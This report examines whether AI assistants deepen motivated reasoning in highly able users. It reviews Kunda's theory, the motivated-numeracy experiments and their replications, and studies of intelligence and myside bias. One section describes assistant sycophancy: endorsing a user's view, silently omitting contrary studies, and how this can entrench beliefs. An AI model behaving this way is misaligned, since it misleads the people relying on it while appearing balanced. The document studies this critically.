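# Do AI assistants strengthen motivated reasoning in highly intelligent users?

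## What motivated reasoning is, and why AI assistants might worsen it in able people

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than to be accurate. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in people who reason alone or react to something they have read. AI assistants change the situation because they produce arguments for almost any position on demand. Some psychologists also think that people with strong numerical and reasoning skills are unusually good at defending what they already want to believe. If so, assistants might do the most damage to the thinking of the people who seem best equipped to use them.

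Suppose an analyst at a transport ministry, who is good with statistics, has favoured a congestion charge for years. For a memo, she asks an assistant for the best arguments for the charge. A minute later she has ten, all of them decent and two of them new to her, and she feels surer of her view. Nothing in the reply is false. But she never asked for the ten best arguments against the charge, which the assistant would have written just as quickly. Is she now more confident than she should be? And has the exchange affected her more than it would have affected a less skilled colleague who made the same request?

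### Kunda's account

The usual starting point is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goal that a reasoner can have. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Each goal works by influencing which beliefs and strategies the person uses. An accuracy goal favours those that seem most appropriate, and a directional goal favours those most likely to produce the desired conclusion.

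The two goals can coexist. The analyst may sincerely want to get the congestion charge right and also want it to be a good idea. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) therefore reserves the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal is strong and dominates, and this report does the same.

The goal need not be political or even social. A forum post called *Why Motivated Reasoning?* gives the example of someone who is still playing a computer game at 10 pm and knows it is time for bed. With nobody else to persuade, they tell themselves that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that another half hour won't hurt.

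The part of Kunda's account that matters most for AI assistants is that people cannot simply believe what they like. On her view, a person with a directional goal still tries to be rational and to build a justification that would persuade "a dispassionate observer". They search memory for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion they want, and if they don't find enough, they combine what they know into new ones. Someone who wants to believe they will do well at university recalls past successes more readily than failures, and perhaps works out a theory of why their personality suits them to study. They sincerely feel they have been fair, because they don't notice that their search was biased or that the same memory could have supported the opposite view. If they can't find a respectable justification, they reluctantly give up the conclusion.

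Kunda suggested that the lopsided search may begin when motivation merely leads people to ask whether the conclusion they want is true. The search then becomes lopsided through an ordinary habit of thought, because people who test a hypothesis tend to look for instances that fit it. A more determined reasoner might go on to ask whether an unwelcome study's method is faulty, its researcher incompetent or its results weak. Kunda left open whether motivation does anything more than prompt such questions. She inferred from this account that motivation causes the bias, while the beliefs and rules a person has available determine how large it gets.

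The worry about assistants and able users comes almost entirely from that implication. People who think quickly and know a lot have more beliefs and rules to draw on, and so does anyone using an assistant. Kunda's directional questions also closely resemble the prompts a user would type.

However, her account can just as easily be read the other way. Someone who knows many rules of inference also knows the ones that would expose a bad justification, and a statistician presumably imagines a dispassionate observer who is harder to convince than the one a novice imagines. Ability could therefore increase both the number of justifications people can produce and the standard those justifications have to meet. Experiments are needed to determine which grows faster.

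### Things that resemble motivated reasoning

*Myside bias*, the broader term, means generating, testing or judging evidence in a way that favours one's existing opinion, whatever the cause. Suppose a student who supports free university tuition has to list arguments on both sides, and writes down six in favour and two against. She may have done so because she wants free tuition to win, or she may have no stake in it and have spent more time around people who argue for it. The list shows myside bias either way, but it shows motivated reasoning only in the first case.

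Giving weight to prior beliefs can look like bias even when it is sensible. A physicist who reads about a perpetual-motion machine will look for the mistake much harder than she would in a paper that reported nothing surprising. She would probably be delighted if the machine worked, but she rightly lets her prior belief outweigh that desire. However, Hutmacher and colleagues point out that relying on earlier evidence is a good strategy only if one gathered that evidence in a reasonable way. Someone who spent ten years choosing sources that agreed with them has a strong prior belief with little justification.

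*Overconfidence* is confidence that exceeds accuracy, and a person can be overconfident without favouring any conclusion. A forecaster who is 90 per cent sure of his prediction for each of a hundred football matches, and gets seventy right, is overconfident even if he doesn't care who wins.

These distinctions are harder to draw in real cases than in invented ones. In politics, people usually already believe what they want to be true. When a committed voter finds fault with a study that contradicts their party's position (*discordant* evidence) and accepts one that supports it (*congruent* evidence), either the desire or the prior belief could explain the difference. Hutmacher and colleagues describe this as a problem of observational equivalence, and it affects most of the research on the subject. An experiment that finds lopsided judgement shows myside bias, but showing a motive behind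 it takes further work, such as measuring what people believe separately from what they want.

### What "able" means

Studies of this question use at least five different traits to pick out able people, and they are not interchangeable.

*Numeracy* is the ability to understand and use numbers. Researchers measure it with a short test of arithmetic and probability. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) used a test with nine items. In a typical item, people work out how many in a thousand will fall ill if the risk is 10 per cent.

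*Cognitive reflection* is the tendency to check a tempting first answer. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* includes this problem: a postcard and a pen cost 150 cents together, and the postcard costs 100 cents more than the pen, so how much is the pen? Most people first think of 50 cents, but then the postcard would cost 150 cents and the pair 200. The answer is 25 cents. Finding it takes a little arithmetic as well as the habit of checking, so a low score on problems like this could mean a lack of either.

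*Fluid intelligence* is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned facts. In the standard test, people work out the missing shape in a grid of abstract shapes. Researchers measure *education* by years of schooling or highest degree, which reflect knowledge and ability but also family background and social circle. An educated person may know more about what their political side thinks, which could produce bias even if reasoning skill plays no part.

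*Actively open-minded thinking* is the disposition to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, class it as a thinking disposition, or cognitive style, rather than a cognitive capacity like working memory. Someone can have a lot of cognitive capacity and very little of this disposition. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs".

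Stanovich and Toplak acknowledge that such a questionnaire has a weakness, because respondents decide for themselves what "beliefs" refers to. Someone thinking about which supermarket has the better deli counter may agree with an item that someone thinking about their religion rejects, even if the two are equally stubborn about the things that matter to them.

So a finding about numerate people may not hold for educated people, and we can't infer much about open-minded people from findings about either group. We assumed that the analyst at the transport ministry is numerate, but she may or may not be open-minded, and that may matter more than her numeracy.

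### What the assistant does

In this literature, *sycophancy* means an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or select evidence for the user's view regardless of its merit. A popular, narrower definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, covers only responses that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviours in them by whether the assistant defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing and omission. They point out that a benchmark designed to detect endorsement of false claims cannot detect an assistant that presents only the facts supporting the user's side.

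For the analyst, three behaviours matter.

- **Agreeing.** She writes that the charge obviously works, and the assistant confirms it. She has gained an endorsement and no new information.
- **Selecting favourable facts.** She mentions her view in passing and asks what the evidence shows. The reply describes five studies that favour the charge and leaves out two that don't. Every sentence is true, and she has no way to tell from the reply that anything is missing.
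- **Writing one-sided arguments on request.** She asks for the best case for the charge and gets it.

The last of these may not be sycophancy. A debating coach or a junior lawyer drafting one side's brief would do the same. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) places sycophancy at the boundary between social alignment, meaning fitting in with the user, and epistemic integrity. On that view, requested advocacy seems acceptable as long as nobody presents it as a balanced assessment. The analyst knows what she asked for and can discount the reply accordingly. She can't do this when the assistant chooses what to include without telling her, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that such selection can distort even an unbiased reasoner's beliefs.

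Knowing that a case is one-sided and discounting it properly are different things, though. *Entrenchment* is a rise in the confidence or extremity of a belief that the total evidence does not justify, and a little arithmetic shows how it could happen to someone who knew exactly what she was asking for. Say the analyst starts out 70 per cent confident that the charge will work. If the assistant could have produced ten equally good arguments against it, then the mere arrival of ten arguments in favour should not move her. Suppose instead that she treats each one as weak, independent evidence, 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the charge works as if it doesn't. Ten of them multiply her odds by 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2, and her confidence climbs to 94 per cent. No single step looks rash. (If some of the arguments contain facts that were new to her and have no counterpart on the other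 side, part of the rise is legitimate, which makes entrenchment awkward to measure outside an invented example.)

### The amplification claim

The argument that assistants entrench errors more in highly able users than in others, or the *amplification claim* for short, has three parts:

1. Ability increases motivated reasoning, or at least increases the supply of justifications for a conclusion the person wants.
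2. Assistants supply justifications as well, and so entrench beliefs.
3. The two effects combine, so that able users are affected more.

In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan argued that people's needs and goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions. He rejected the natural assumption, which Premise 1 also contradicts, that bias comes from hasty thinking and careful thinkers therefore escape it. The best-known version of the premise is *motivated numeracy*, the hypothesis that numerate people use their skill selectively, so that political bias grows with numeracy. To test it, researchers give people numerical data to interpret, as Kahan and his colleagues did in the experiment that made the idea famous, and compare their accuracy when the correct reading fits their politics and when it conflicts with them. If the gap between the two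 is no wider among numerate people, the hypothesis is wrong, even if they do better on both kinds of problem.

Even a wider gap would leave some doubt because, as Stagnaro and colleagues note, people who score higher on reasoning tasks may rely more on their prior beliefs without relying more on their political identities. The weaker version of the premise, that able people can supply more arguments for their own side, needs a different test, in which people list arguments on both sides of a question. This version is wrong if able people list no more arguments for their own side than others do. If they list more for both sides in equal measure, it is technically true but gives little cause for alarm.

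Testing premise 2 requires an experiment with a group that gets no assistant. Comparing a flattering assistant with a blunt one can show that flattery matters, but not that people would have been better off alone. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a suitable experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Participants said which way they were leaning on a decision, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, an ordinary assistant or a more sycophantic one. The researchers measured whether people who leaned in opposite directions ended up further apart or closer together. They also scored the conversations separately for one-sided considerations, agreement and flattery. If people who use an assistant end up no more extreme and no more overconfident than people who don't, premise 2 is false for that assistant and that kind of question.

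Premise 3 is a claim about a *moderator*, a trait that changes the size of an effect. In the simplest statistical form,

entrenchment = b₀ + b₁ × assistant + b₂ × ability + b₃ × (assistant × ability)

where "assistant" is 1 for people randomly given one and 0 for everyone else, and "ability" is a test score measured from the average. Premise 2 says that b₁ is positive: an assistant entrenches the beliefs of a person of average ability. The amplification claim needs b₃ to be positive as well, and a well-measured b₃ of zero or less would refute it.

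Premise 3 doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose the analyst can think of six good arguments for the congestion charge unaided, and her less skilled colleague can think of two. The assistant brings both of them up to ten. She gains four arguments and he gains eight, so if having more justifications entrenches a belief, his should harden more. In this case the assistant substitutes for ability, and b₃ is negative.

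b₃ is positive only if the assistant complements ability instead. That could happen if the analyst writes more precise requests, recognises which of the ten arguments would withstand a hostile reader's criticism, and repairs the ones that wouldn't. But the same skills would let her notice what the ten arguments leave out and ask for the case against. Her choice probably depends less on her numeracy than on how open-minded she is. An experiment that measured only numeracy could therefore find no average effect even if some able users became more entrenched and others less.

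## The experiment that linked numeracy to political bias, and its replications

The amplification claim's first premise, that ability increases motivated reasoning, is well known largely because of one experiment about a table of four numbers. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) asked American adults what the table showed and reported that the most numerate people disagreed most along political lines. The result has been debated for more than ten years, since Kahan and colleagues (2013) circulated it as a working paper with the same title. Stagnaro and colleagues note that people often describe the experiment as the strongest empirical evidence for motivated numeracy.

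### The task

In the version with no political content, participants read that medical researchers had developed a new cream for skin rashes. Rashes can get better or worse on their own, so the researchers had given the cream to one group of patients and not to another. After two weeks, they counted how many people in each group had got better and how many had got worse.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
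|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who didn't.

Readers who focus on the largest number in the table, 223, can make two mistakes. Someone who reads along the top row sees that about three times as many cream users got better as got worse, and concludes that the cream works, ignoring what happened to the people who didn't use it. Someone who reads down the first column sees that 223 people got better with the cream and only 107 without it, and reaches the same conclusion, ignoring that 298 people used the cream and only 128 did not.

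The correct comparison is between proportions:

- with the cream, 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 74.8 per cent got better
- without it, 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 83.6 per cent got better

So patients did better without the cream. About three people recovered for every one who got worse with the cream, compared with about five without it. These ratios are easy to estimate without a calculator, but a person first has to realise that they are what matter. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* adds that comparing fractions is slower and harder than the whole-number arithmetic people have practised for years. Kahan and colleagues chose the four numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

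Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. In their table, 74.8 per cent of patients who used the cream got worse, compared with 83.6 per cent of patients who didn't use it, so the right answer was that the cream helped.

The political version used the same numbers. Participants read that a city government was deciding whether to ban private citizens from carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows now stood for cities with and without a ban, and the columns for cities where crime had gone down or up. The researchers swapped the headings here too, so some people saw data showing that the ban reduced crime and others saw data showing that it increased crime. Each participant saw only one of the four tables.

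### What identity protection predicts

Kahan and colleagues designed the experiment to choose between two explanations of why the public still disagrees about questions that science can answer. The first, which they called the science comprehension thesis, is that many people reason badly about evidence. If this explanation is right, numerate people should read the gun table correctly whichever side it favours, and the political gap should shrink as numeracy rises.

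The second explanation, which the researchers preferred, is identity-protective cognition. One voter's opinion about handguns has no effect on the crime rate, so being wrong does that voter no harm. But a person whose opinion seems disloyal to friends and colleagues can lose their trust, and perhaps work. Kahan and colleagues therefore thought it makes sense for individuals to interpret evidence in their group's favour, even though the result is disastrous when everybody does it. They also thought the conditions for it are rare. For example, Americans don't divide politically over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, because the answer isn't a sign of membership in any group.

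If this explanation is right, numeracy should help people read the table mainly when their first impression is unwelcome. Suppose the data, correctly read, show that the ban reduced crime. Both shortcuts then suggest that it increased crime. A liberal who supports gun control dislikes that answer and has a reason to look again, and if she is numerate she will find the proportions. A conservative who opposes gun control likes the answer and stops there, however good he is with numbers. If the headings are swapped, the conservative has a reason to look again and the liberal stops. The gap in accuracy between congruent and discordant data should therefore be widest among the most numerate.

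### What Kahan and colleagues found

The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. The researchers placed each on a single left–right scale, based on party and ideology, and gave them a numeracy test on which they averaged 3.7 correct answers. Across all four versions of the table, 59 per cent chose the wrong answer, more than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

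When the table was about skin cream, people's politics made no real difference to whether they read it correctly, but their numeracy made a large difference. Three quarters of the people in the top tenth for numeracy read it correctly, compared with 48 per cent of those in the top half. When the table was about a gun ban, only 57 per cent of the top tenth read it correctly.

The researchers used a regression model to estimate the bias at two levels of numeracy. Among partisans who answered three questions correctly on the numeracy test, those whose side the gun data favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those on the other side. Among partisans with seven correct answers, the gap was 45 points, an increase of 20 points with a margin of error of 16.

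The model also shows where the growth came from. The next table gives how much more likely, in percentage points, high-numeracy partisans were than low-numeracy ones to read the gun data correctly.

| | Data congruent with their politics | Data discordant with their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Kahan and colleagues used the left-hand column to rule out the simple explanation that people ticked their own side's answer without looking at the numbers. If partisans had done that, the less numerate would have done as well as the more numerate when the data supported their side.

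The right-hand column matters more for the amplification claim. Numerate partisans were no more likely than others to misread unwelcome data, and may have been slightly less likely. Their gap was wider only because they did much better when the data suited them. So even if the result is entirely correct, it means that able people's ability stopped helping them when the evidence went against their side, not that they make more errors than others.

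Given the margin of error, the growth could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. In the regression, the term that captures the growth has a z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.17, just above the conventional threshold for statistical significance of 1.96. If the true effect were equal to the estimate, a new experiment of the same size would pass that threshold only about 58 per cent of the time. Some failed replications were therefore likely even if the effect was real. But a result this close to the threshold could also easily have been luck.

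The sample also included few highly numerate people. About a tenth of it, roughly 110 people, got seven or more answers right. Half of those would have seen a gun table, leaving about 14 for each combination of political side and table. The model uses everyone else's answers too, but its estimate for numerate partisans depends heavily on a few dozen people.

Kahan and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the gun ban increased crime. They suggested that many people on both sides expected a gun ban not to work. If so, prior beliefs as well as political loyalties may have influenced the answers.

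### The quarrel over samples

Kahan and Peters repeated the experiment with 1,596 people and reported the same result. The first well-known failure to replicate it came from outside their group. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) gave 76 Brown University undergraduates nine problems each, on subjects that included gun control, affirmative action and anti-bias training for police. The main analysis left out the problems that nearly everyone solved. It also excluded 21 students who had not seen a suitable mix of the remaining problems, which left 55.

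These students read data more accurately when it agreed with their views, but the gap was practically the same in the more numerate half of the group (25 points) as in the less numerate half (26 points).

Ballarini and Sloman also tried to reduce the bias by having some of the students choose among competing interpretations of the data, one of which was correct, before answering. Among these students the gap was only 3 points in the more numerate half and 11 points in the less numerate half. But the less numerate students also became less accurate overall, and people who get nearly everything wrong will show a small gap whether or not they are biased.

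Ballarini and Sloman wrote in their abstract that they had "failed to replicate" the effect. Kahan objected, and the statistician Andrew Gelman published the email exchange on his blog. Kahan argued that their sample was too small, and varied too little in politics and numeracy, to test his finding, and he asked them to remove the phrase. Ballarini agreed that they should have used a different word. Sloman at first conceded that they had not failed to replicate any specific study, but he stood by the report in a later email. Gelman sided with Kahan and thought the new data were probably too noisy to be very informative. A guest post on Kahan's website, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), used the paper as an example of how replication goes wrong in practice.

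Kahan was right about this study. Only 5 per cent of the students leaned Republican, and few were bad with numbers (the group averaged 6.25 out of nine on the numeracy test). Ballarini and Sloman had acknowledged in their paper that the sample might be too small.

Large samples are also useful here for a general statistical reason. Researchers can estimate a political gap by comparing two halves of their participants. To find out whether the gap is wider among numerate people, they have to split the participants into quarters and compare two gaps, which doubles the margin of error. Detecting that the gap is 10 points wider among numerate people therefore takes about four times as many participants as detecting a 10-point gap.

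Kahan and Peters replied in a 2017 paper, *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are Greatly Exaggerated*. Stagnaro and colleagues summarise their position as being that a proper test needs a large sample that represents typical Americans, and that the replications that failed may have done so because they used small samples of people who were easy to recruit.

### Later replications

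Results over the next few years were confusing, partly because researchers used the same name for different things. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) replaced the gun ban with a strict entry policy for immigrants and asked whether it increased or decreased radicalisation. They planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money at 746, most of them British. All participants first spent ten minutes researching their topic online, which Kahan's had not done.

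Connor and colleagues measured political outlook on two scales, one for attitudes to hierarchy and one for individualism. On both scales, people read the immigration table more accurately when it suited their outlook. This gap in accuracy did not grow significantly with numeracy on either scale, with p-values of 0.72 and 0.87. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.) The researchers still reported that they had reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", by which they meant the political gap itself. They did not reproduce the effect if the term means that the gap grows with numeracy.

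The number of successful replications depends on how success is defined. Connor and colleagues list several earlier successes, including three studies of firearms regulation by Khanna and Sood and a study of 1,347 people by Washburn and Skitka, which covered guns, health care, nuclear power and same-sex marriage. Stagnaro and colleagues count a replication as successful only if the gap grew with numeracy. They name only one independent team that found this, Nurse and Grant, who gave 504 Australians a table about climate change.

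Stagnaro and colleagues list six failed replications and three with mixed results, compared with that one success. One of the failed replications, by Lind and colleagues, had a reasonably large sample of about a thousand people. They were asked about the effects of taking in refugees, and 69.3 per cent read the table correctly when it agreed with their beliefs, compared with 50.5 per cent when it did not. The difference was no larger among numerate participants.

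*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) is among the mixed results. "Preregistered" means that the researchers committed to a plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to go looking for a favourable analysis afterwards. Three members of that team later worked on *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), which refers to a recent preregistered replication that failed to support the idea that numeracy makes the bias worse. If this is the 2021 study, they saw its results as less supportive of that idea than Stagnaro and colleagues did.

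By about 2022 many replications had failed, but defenders of the original finding could answer that most of these used samples that were too small, too liberal or not American. Settling the dispute required a large, representative sample of Americans.

### A test that met the objection

In January 2022, Stagnaro and colleagues surveyed 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel whose members a research organisation selects by probability sampling. This avoids the main weakness of online volunteer samples, which is that participants select themselves. Before starting, the team preregistered the study and consulted one of the original authors, who confirmed that the panel was representative enough to answer the earlier criticism.

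Each participant was randomly assigned to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants stated their position and took a numeracy test. They then read a table about cities that had or had not adopted a relevant policy. The table contained the same four numbers Kahan and colleagues had used.

The analysis had the same form as the test for a moderator:

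probability of a correct reading = c₀ + c₁ × congruent + c₂ × numeracy + c₃ × (congruent × numeracy)

Here "congruent" is 1 if the table favours the participant's political side and 0 if it favours the other. Motivated numeracy requires c₃ to be positive. In its purest form, c₂ would also be zero, because numeracy would not help people interpret a table that favoured the other side.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it favoured their side. This gap barely changed when the researchers controlled for prior beliefs about the topic. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether the data favoured people's side (coefficient 0.111) or went against it (0.110). The estimate of c₃ was 0.002 (p = 0.94), meaning that the gap widened by a fifth of a percentage point for each unit of numeracy.

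On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the gap was 19 points among people below the median for numeracy and only 2 points among those above it. This is the opposite of the original pattern and would suggest that numeracy reduces the bias, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.089). The taxation result leaned towards the original pattern and was not significant either (p = 0.069). With five topics and fewer than 500 participants on each, one would expect some results to lean each way by chance.

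The combined result is much stronger evidence. About half of Kahan's participants read about skin cream, so roughly four times as many people read a political table in the new study as in the old one. If numeracy widened the gap on all five topics by as much as Kahan and colleagues had estimated, Stagnaro and colleagues would almost certainly have seen it. Their paper contains at least one misprint, since the confidence interval for the overall effect of numeracy does not include the estimate itself. But the coefficients for congruent and discordant data are nearly identical, which is enough to show that numeracy did not widen the gap by that much.

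The original finding could still have been true in 2013, if American politics changed in the nine years between the surveys or if gun control was once unusually divisive among numerate people. The data do not rule this out. But motivated numeracy would then be a fact about one topic at one time, rather than a general fact about how able people reason, and would give little reason to expect trouble when able people ask assistants about congestion charges.

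### The gap that remains

Later studies have found the political gap much more consistently than its growth with numeracy, but not every study has found it. Maguire and colleagues tested 1,500 Americans in October 2020, just before a presidential election, with tables about face masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. These subjects were among those that most divided the parties at the time, yet Democrats and Republicans read the tables equally well whichever side the data favoured, and numeracy did not change that.

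People's expectations did influence their conclusions. A table comparing the symptoms of COVID-19 and influenza had two versions, which supported opposite conclusions. Averaged over both versions, 86 per cent of people concluded that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19.

The gap also depends on how much calculation the table requires. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, asked people in Britain whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased or decreased support for Islamic extremism. Participants tried the problem once and then saw it again with some help. In the first experiment, with 974 people, a text explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, the researchers printed the percentages in the table, and the bias fell substantially. The second attempt can't fully explain this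 drop, since people in the first experiment had one too.

This fits Kunda's view that people need a plausible justification for the conclusion they want. A partisan who sees only the raw numbers can sincerely reason that 223 is more than 107 and stop there. Showing the percentages removes that justification. Another possible explanation is that people who find the calculation too hard guess the answer that matches what they already believe.

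Difficulty can't fully explain the bias, though. Gustafsson and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which other researchers gave people easy, intermediate or difficult tables. The bias was only slightly smaller with the easy ones. In one easy table, for example, the top row had 20 against 10 and the bottom row had 15 against 15. Even a careless glance along the top row gives the right answer, but some people still got it wrong when they disliked that answer.

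That experiment also did not find that political bias grew with numeracy, but it was a weaker test of Kahan's explanation than it looks. His explanation relies on numerate people seeing past a misleading first impression when they have a reason to. In the example of a difficult table, with 25 against 7 in the top row and 32 against 18 in the bottom row, one common shortcut, comparing the two numbers in the top row, also gives the correct answer.

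Gustafsson and colleagues controlled for numeracy, so their experiments do not test whether it widens the gap. However, they conclude from earlier work that numeracy helps people solve such problems but may not affect the bias. *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, which used a different task, likewise reports that numeracy did not change the direction in which people's attitudes biased their judgements.

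The evidence from these tables therefore gives little support to the strong version of the first premise. Numerate people make fewer mistakes than others and are not reliably more biased. But numeracy doesn't reliably protect them from bias either, because in the best study congruent data improved their accuracy as much as anyone else's. If congestion charges divided voters as sharply as taxes or policing do, the analyst at the transport ministry would misread a table about them less often than her less numerate colleague. But both would misread it more often when it counted against their own side, and by about the same margin.

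## Does intelligence increase bias, leave it unchanged, or reduce it?

Numeracy is only one kind of ability, and people rarely encounter political evidence as a table of four numbers. More often, they weigh arguments, choose what to read, think of reasons for a view or decide whether to believe a headline. Researchers have compared more and less able people on all of these tasks, using tests of intelligence, cognitive reflection and political knowledge. Their results conflict, partly because they have used the word "bias" for different things.

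### What each answer predicts

Intelligence could increase bias, leave it unchanged, or reduce it. The invented figures below show how often people would judge evidence correctly in each case. The gap between the first two columns measures bias.

| | Congruent evidence | Discordant evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able people | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Able people, if ability magnifies bias | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
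| Able people, if ability is unrelated to bias | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Able people, if ability reduces bias | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

Whether intelligence increases bias, leaves it unchanged or reduces it, more intelligent people judge evidence against their opinions more accurately than less intelligent people do. So finding that intelligent people are better at accepting unwelcome facts does not show that they are less biased. If intelligence is unrelated to bias, they judge such evidence correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for less intelligent people, but their opinions still distort their judgement as much as anyone else's. They could even be the most biased group and still be the most accurate.

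Accuracy matters more than the gap for many practical purposes. For example, someone choosing an adviser would sensibly prefer any of the able groups in the table. But the first premise of the amplification claim is about the gap, so a test of that premise has to measure both columns.

### The case for magnification

The idea that ability magnifies bias began with a puzzle in American opinion surveys. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) lists many surveys in which partisans who score higher on measures such as education, science literacy and numeracy tend to disagree more about climate change, the risks of fracking and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. This is puzzling because one might expect better-informed people to agree more about the facts. Perhaps these partisans use their skills to defend their side. But educated partisans may also follow more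 political news, from different sources, and a survey can't separate the two explanations.

Taber and Lodge (2006) tried to observe the process directly. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* reports their two experiments, with 126 and 136 students from introductory politics courses. In one task, each student could open eight of 16 hidden arguments about gun control or affirmative action. Labels showed which organisation had made each argument, so the students knew which side it would take before opening it. In another, they rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. The researchers repeatedly asked them to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the issue to other students.

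Taber and Lodge then compared the third of the students who knew most about politics with the third who knew least. The knowledgeable students chose 70 to 75 per cent of their arguments from their own side. They rated arguments they agreed with as stronger, which the least knowledgeable students mostly did not do. They also spent longer reading arguments they disagreed with. When asked to write down their thoughts in the second experiment, the knowledgeable students wrote more and were more inclined to attack arguments they disagreed with and support those they agreed with. Taber and Lodge had predicted these results, reasoning that knowledgeable people have "greater ammunition".

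This closely matches the first premise, except that Taber and Lodge measured political knowledge rather than intelligence. Their test had 17 factual questions, such as what proportion of Congress is needed to override a presidential veto. Someone of average intelligence who follows politics closely would do well on it, and would probably care more about gun control than someone who doesn't.

The groups were also small, with 17 to 24 students in each third for a given issue and experiment. The evidence that knowledge makes people's attitudes more extreme is less consistent than the evidence about how they treat arguments. After choosing which arguments about affirmative action to read, the most knowledgeable students held attitudes about 33 per cent more extreme than before, while the least knowledgeable had not become more extreme. After rating arguments on the same issue, the increases were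 about 27 per cent for the most knowledgeable and 20 per cent for the least, and the study was far too small to tell those apart. On gun control, the two groups clearly differed after rating arguments but not after choosing them.

Kahan (2013) reported that bias increased with cognitive reflection, which is closer to an ability. Participants took a reflection test and read that it measured open-minded thinking. Some then read that people who accept climate change tend to score higher on it, and others read that climate sceptics do. People on the left rated the test as more valid when they read that accepters scored higher, and people on the right when they read that sceptics did. The difference was largest among the highest scorers.

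### Intelligence and the supply of arguments

These tasks are all quite different from asking an assistant for the best case for a congestion charge. The closest human parallel is an older set of experiments in which people had to supply the arguments themselves. The education researcher David Perkins described them in a 1986 report for the US agency that funded them, which a journal later published as *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019). The journal's editor thought the report might contain the first use of the term "myside bias".

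In one experiment, 20 high-school students wrote down their thoughts about school funding or a freeze on nuclear weapons. On average, they gave 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other. They also took a short vocabulary-based IQ test. IQ had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of arguments for their own side, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Its correlation with the number of arguments for the other side was −0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group this small.

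Perkins checked the result in data he had already collected from 99 college, graduate and law students. Intelligence had a correlation of 0.37 with the number of own-side arguments and −0.08 with the number of opposing arguments. Judges' ratings of the arguments' quality showed almost the same pattern. So the more intelligent students wrote longer and better cases for what they already thought, but not for the opposing view.

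The pattern did not appear among another 36 high-school students, and Perkins had no explanation. It may have been chance, because a sample of 36 will fail to detect a true correlation of 0.37 about four times in ten.

A more serious problem is that the 99 students came from three very different courses. Before any instruction, the law students gave an average of 4.1 arguments for their own side and the college freshmen gave 2.4, while both groups gave 0.9 for the other side. If the law students also had the highest IQ scores, which seems likely at a prestigious law school, some of the correlation may reflect who goes to law school rather than an effect of intelligence.

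After the 20 high-school students in Perkins's study had finished their lists, an interviewer gave them a series of general prompts, including requests for more arguments against their own position. The students added 4.9 arguments for the other side and 3.8 for their own, which left their lists almost balanced. The prompts contained no information about the issue, so the students could already argue against their own position but hadn't thought to do it.

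When students were prompted for more arguments, IQ correlated at 0.64 with new arguments for their own side and at 0.40 with new arguments for the other side. Perkins reported the second correlation as not significant, but with 20 people a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant. The more intelligent students may well have been better at finding arguments for both sides when prompted.

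The longer lists had less influence on the students' beliefs. Only three of the 20 changed their minds, and the more intelligent students tended to become more confident in their original position, even though they had just produced a fairly balanced set of arguments.

### The case for no relationship

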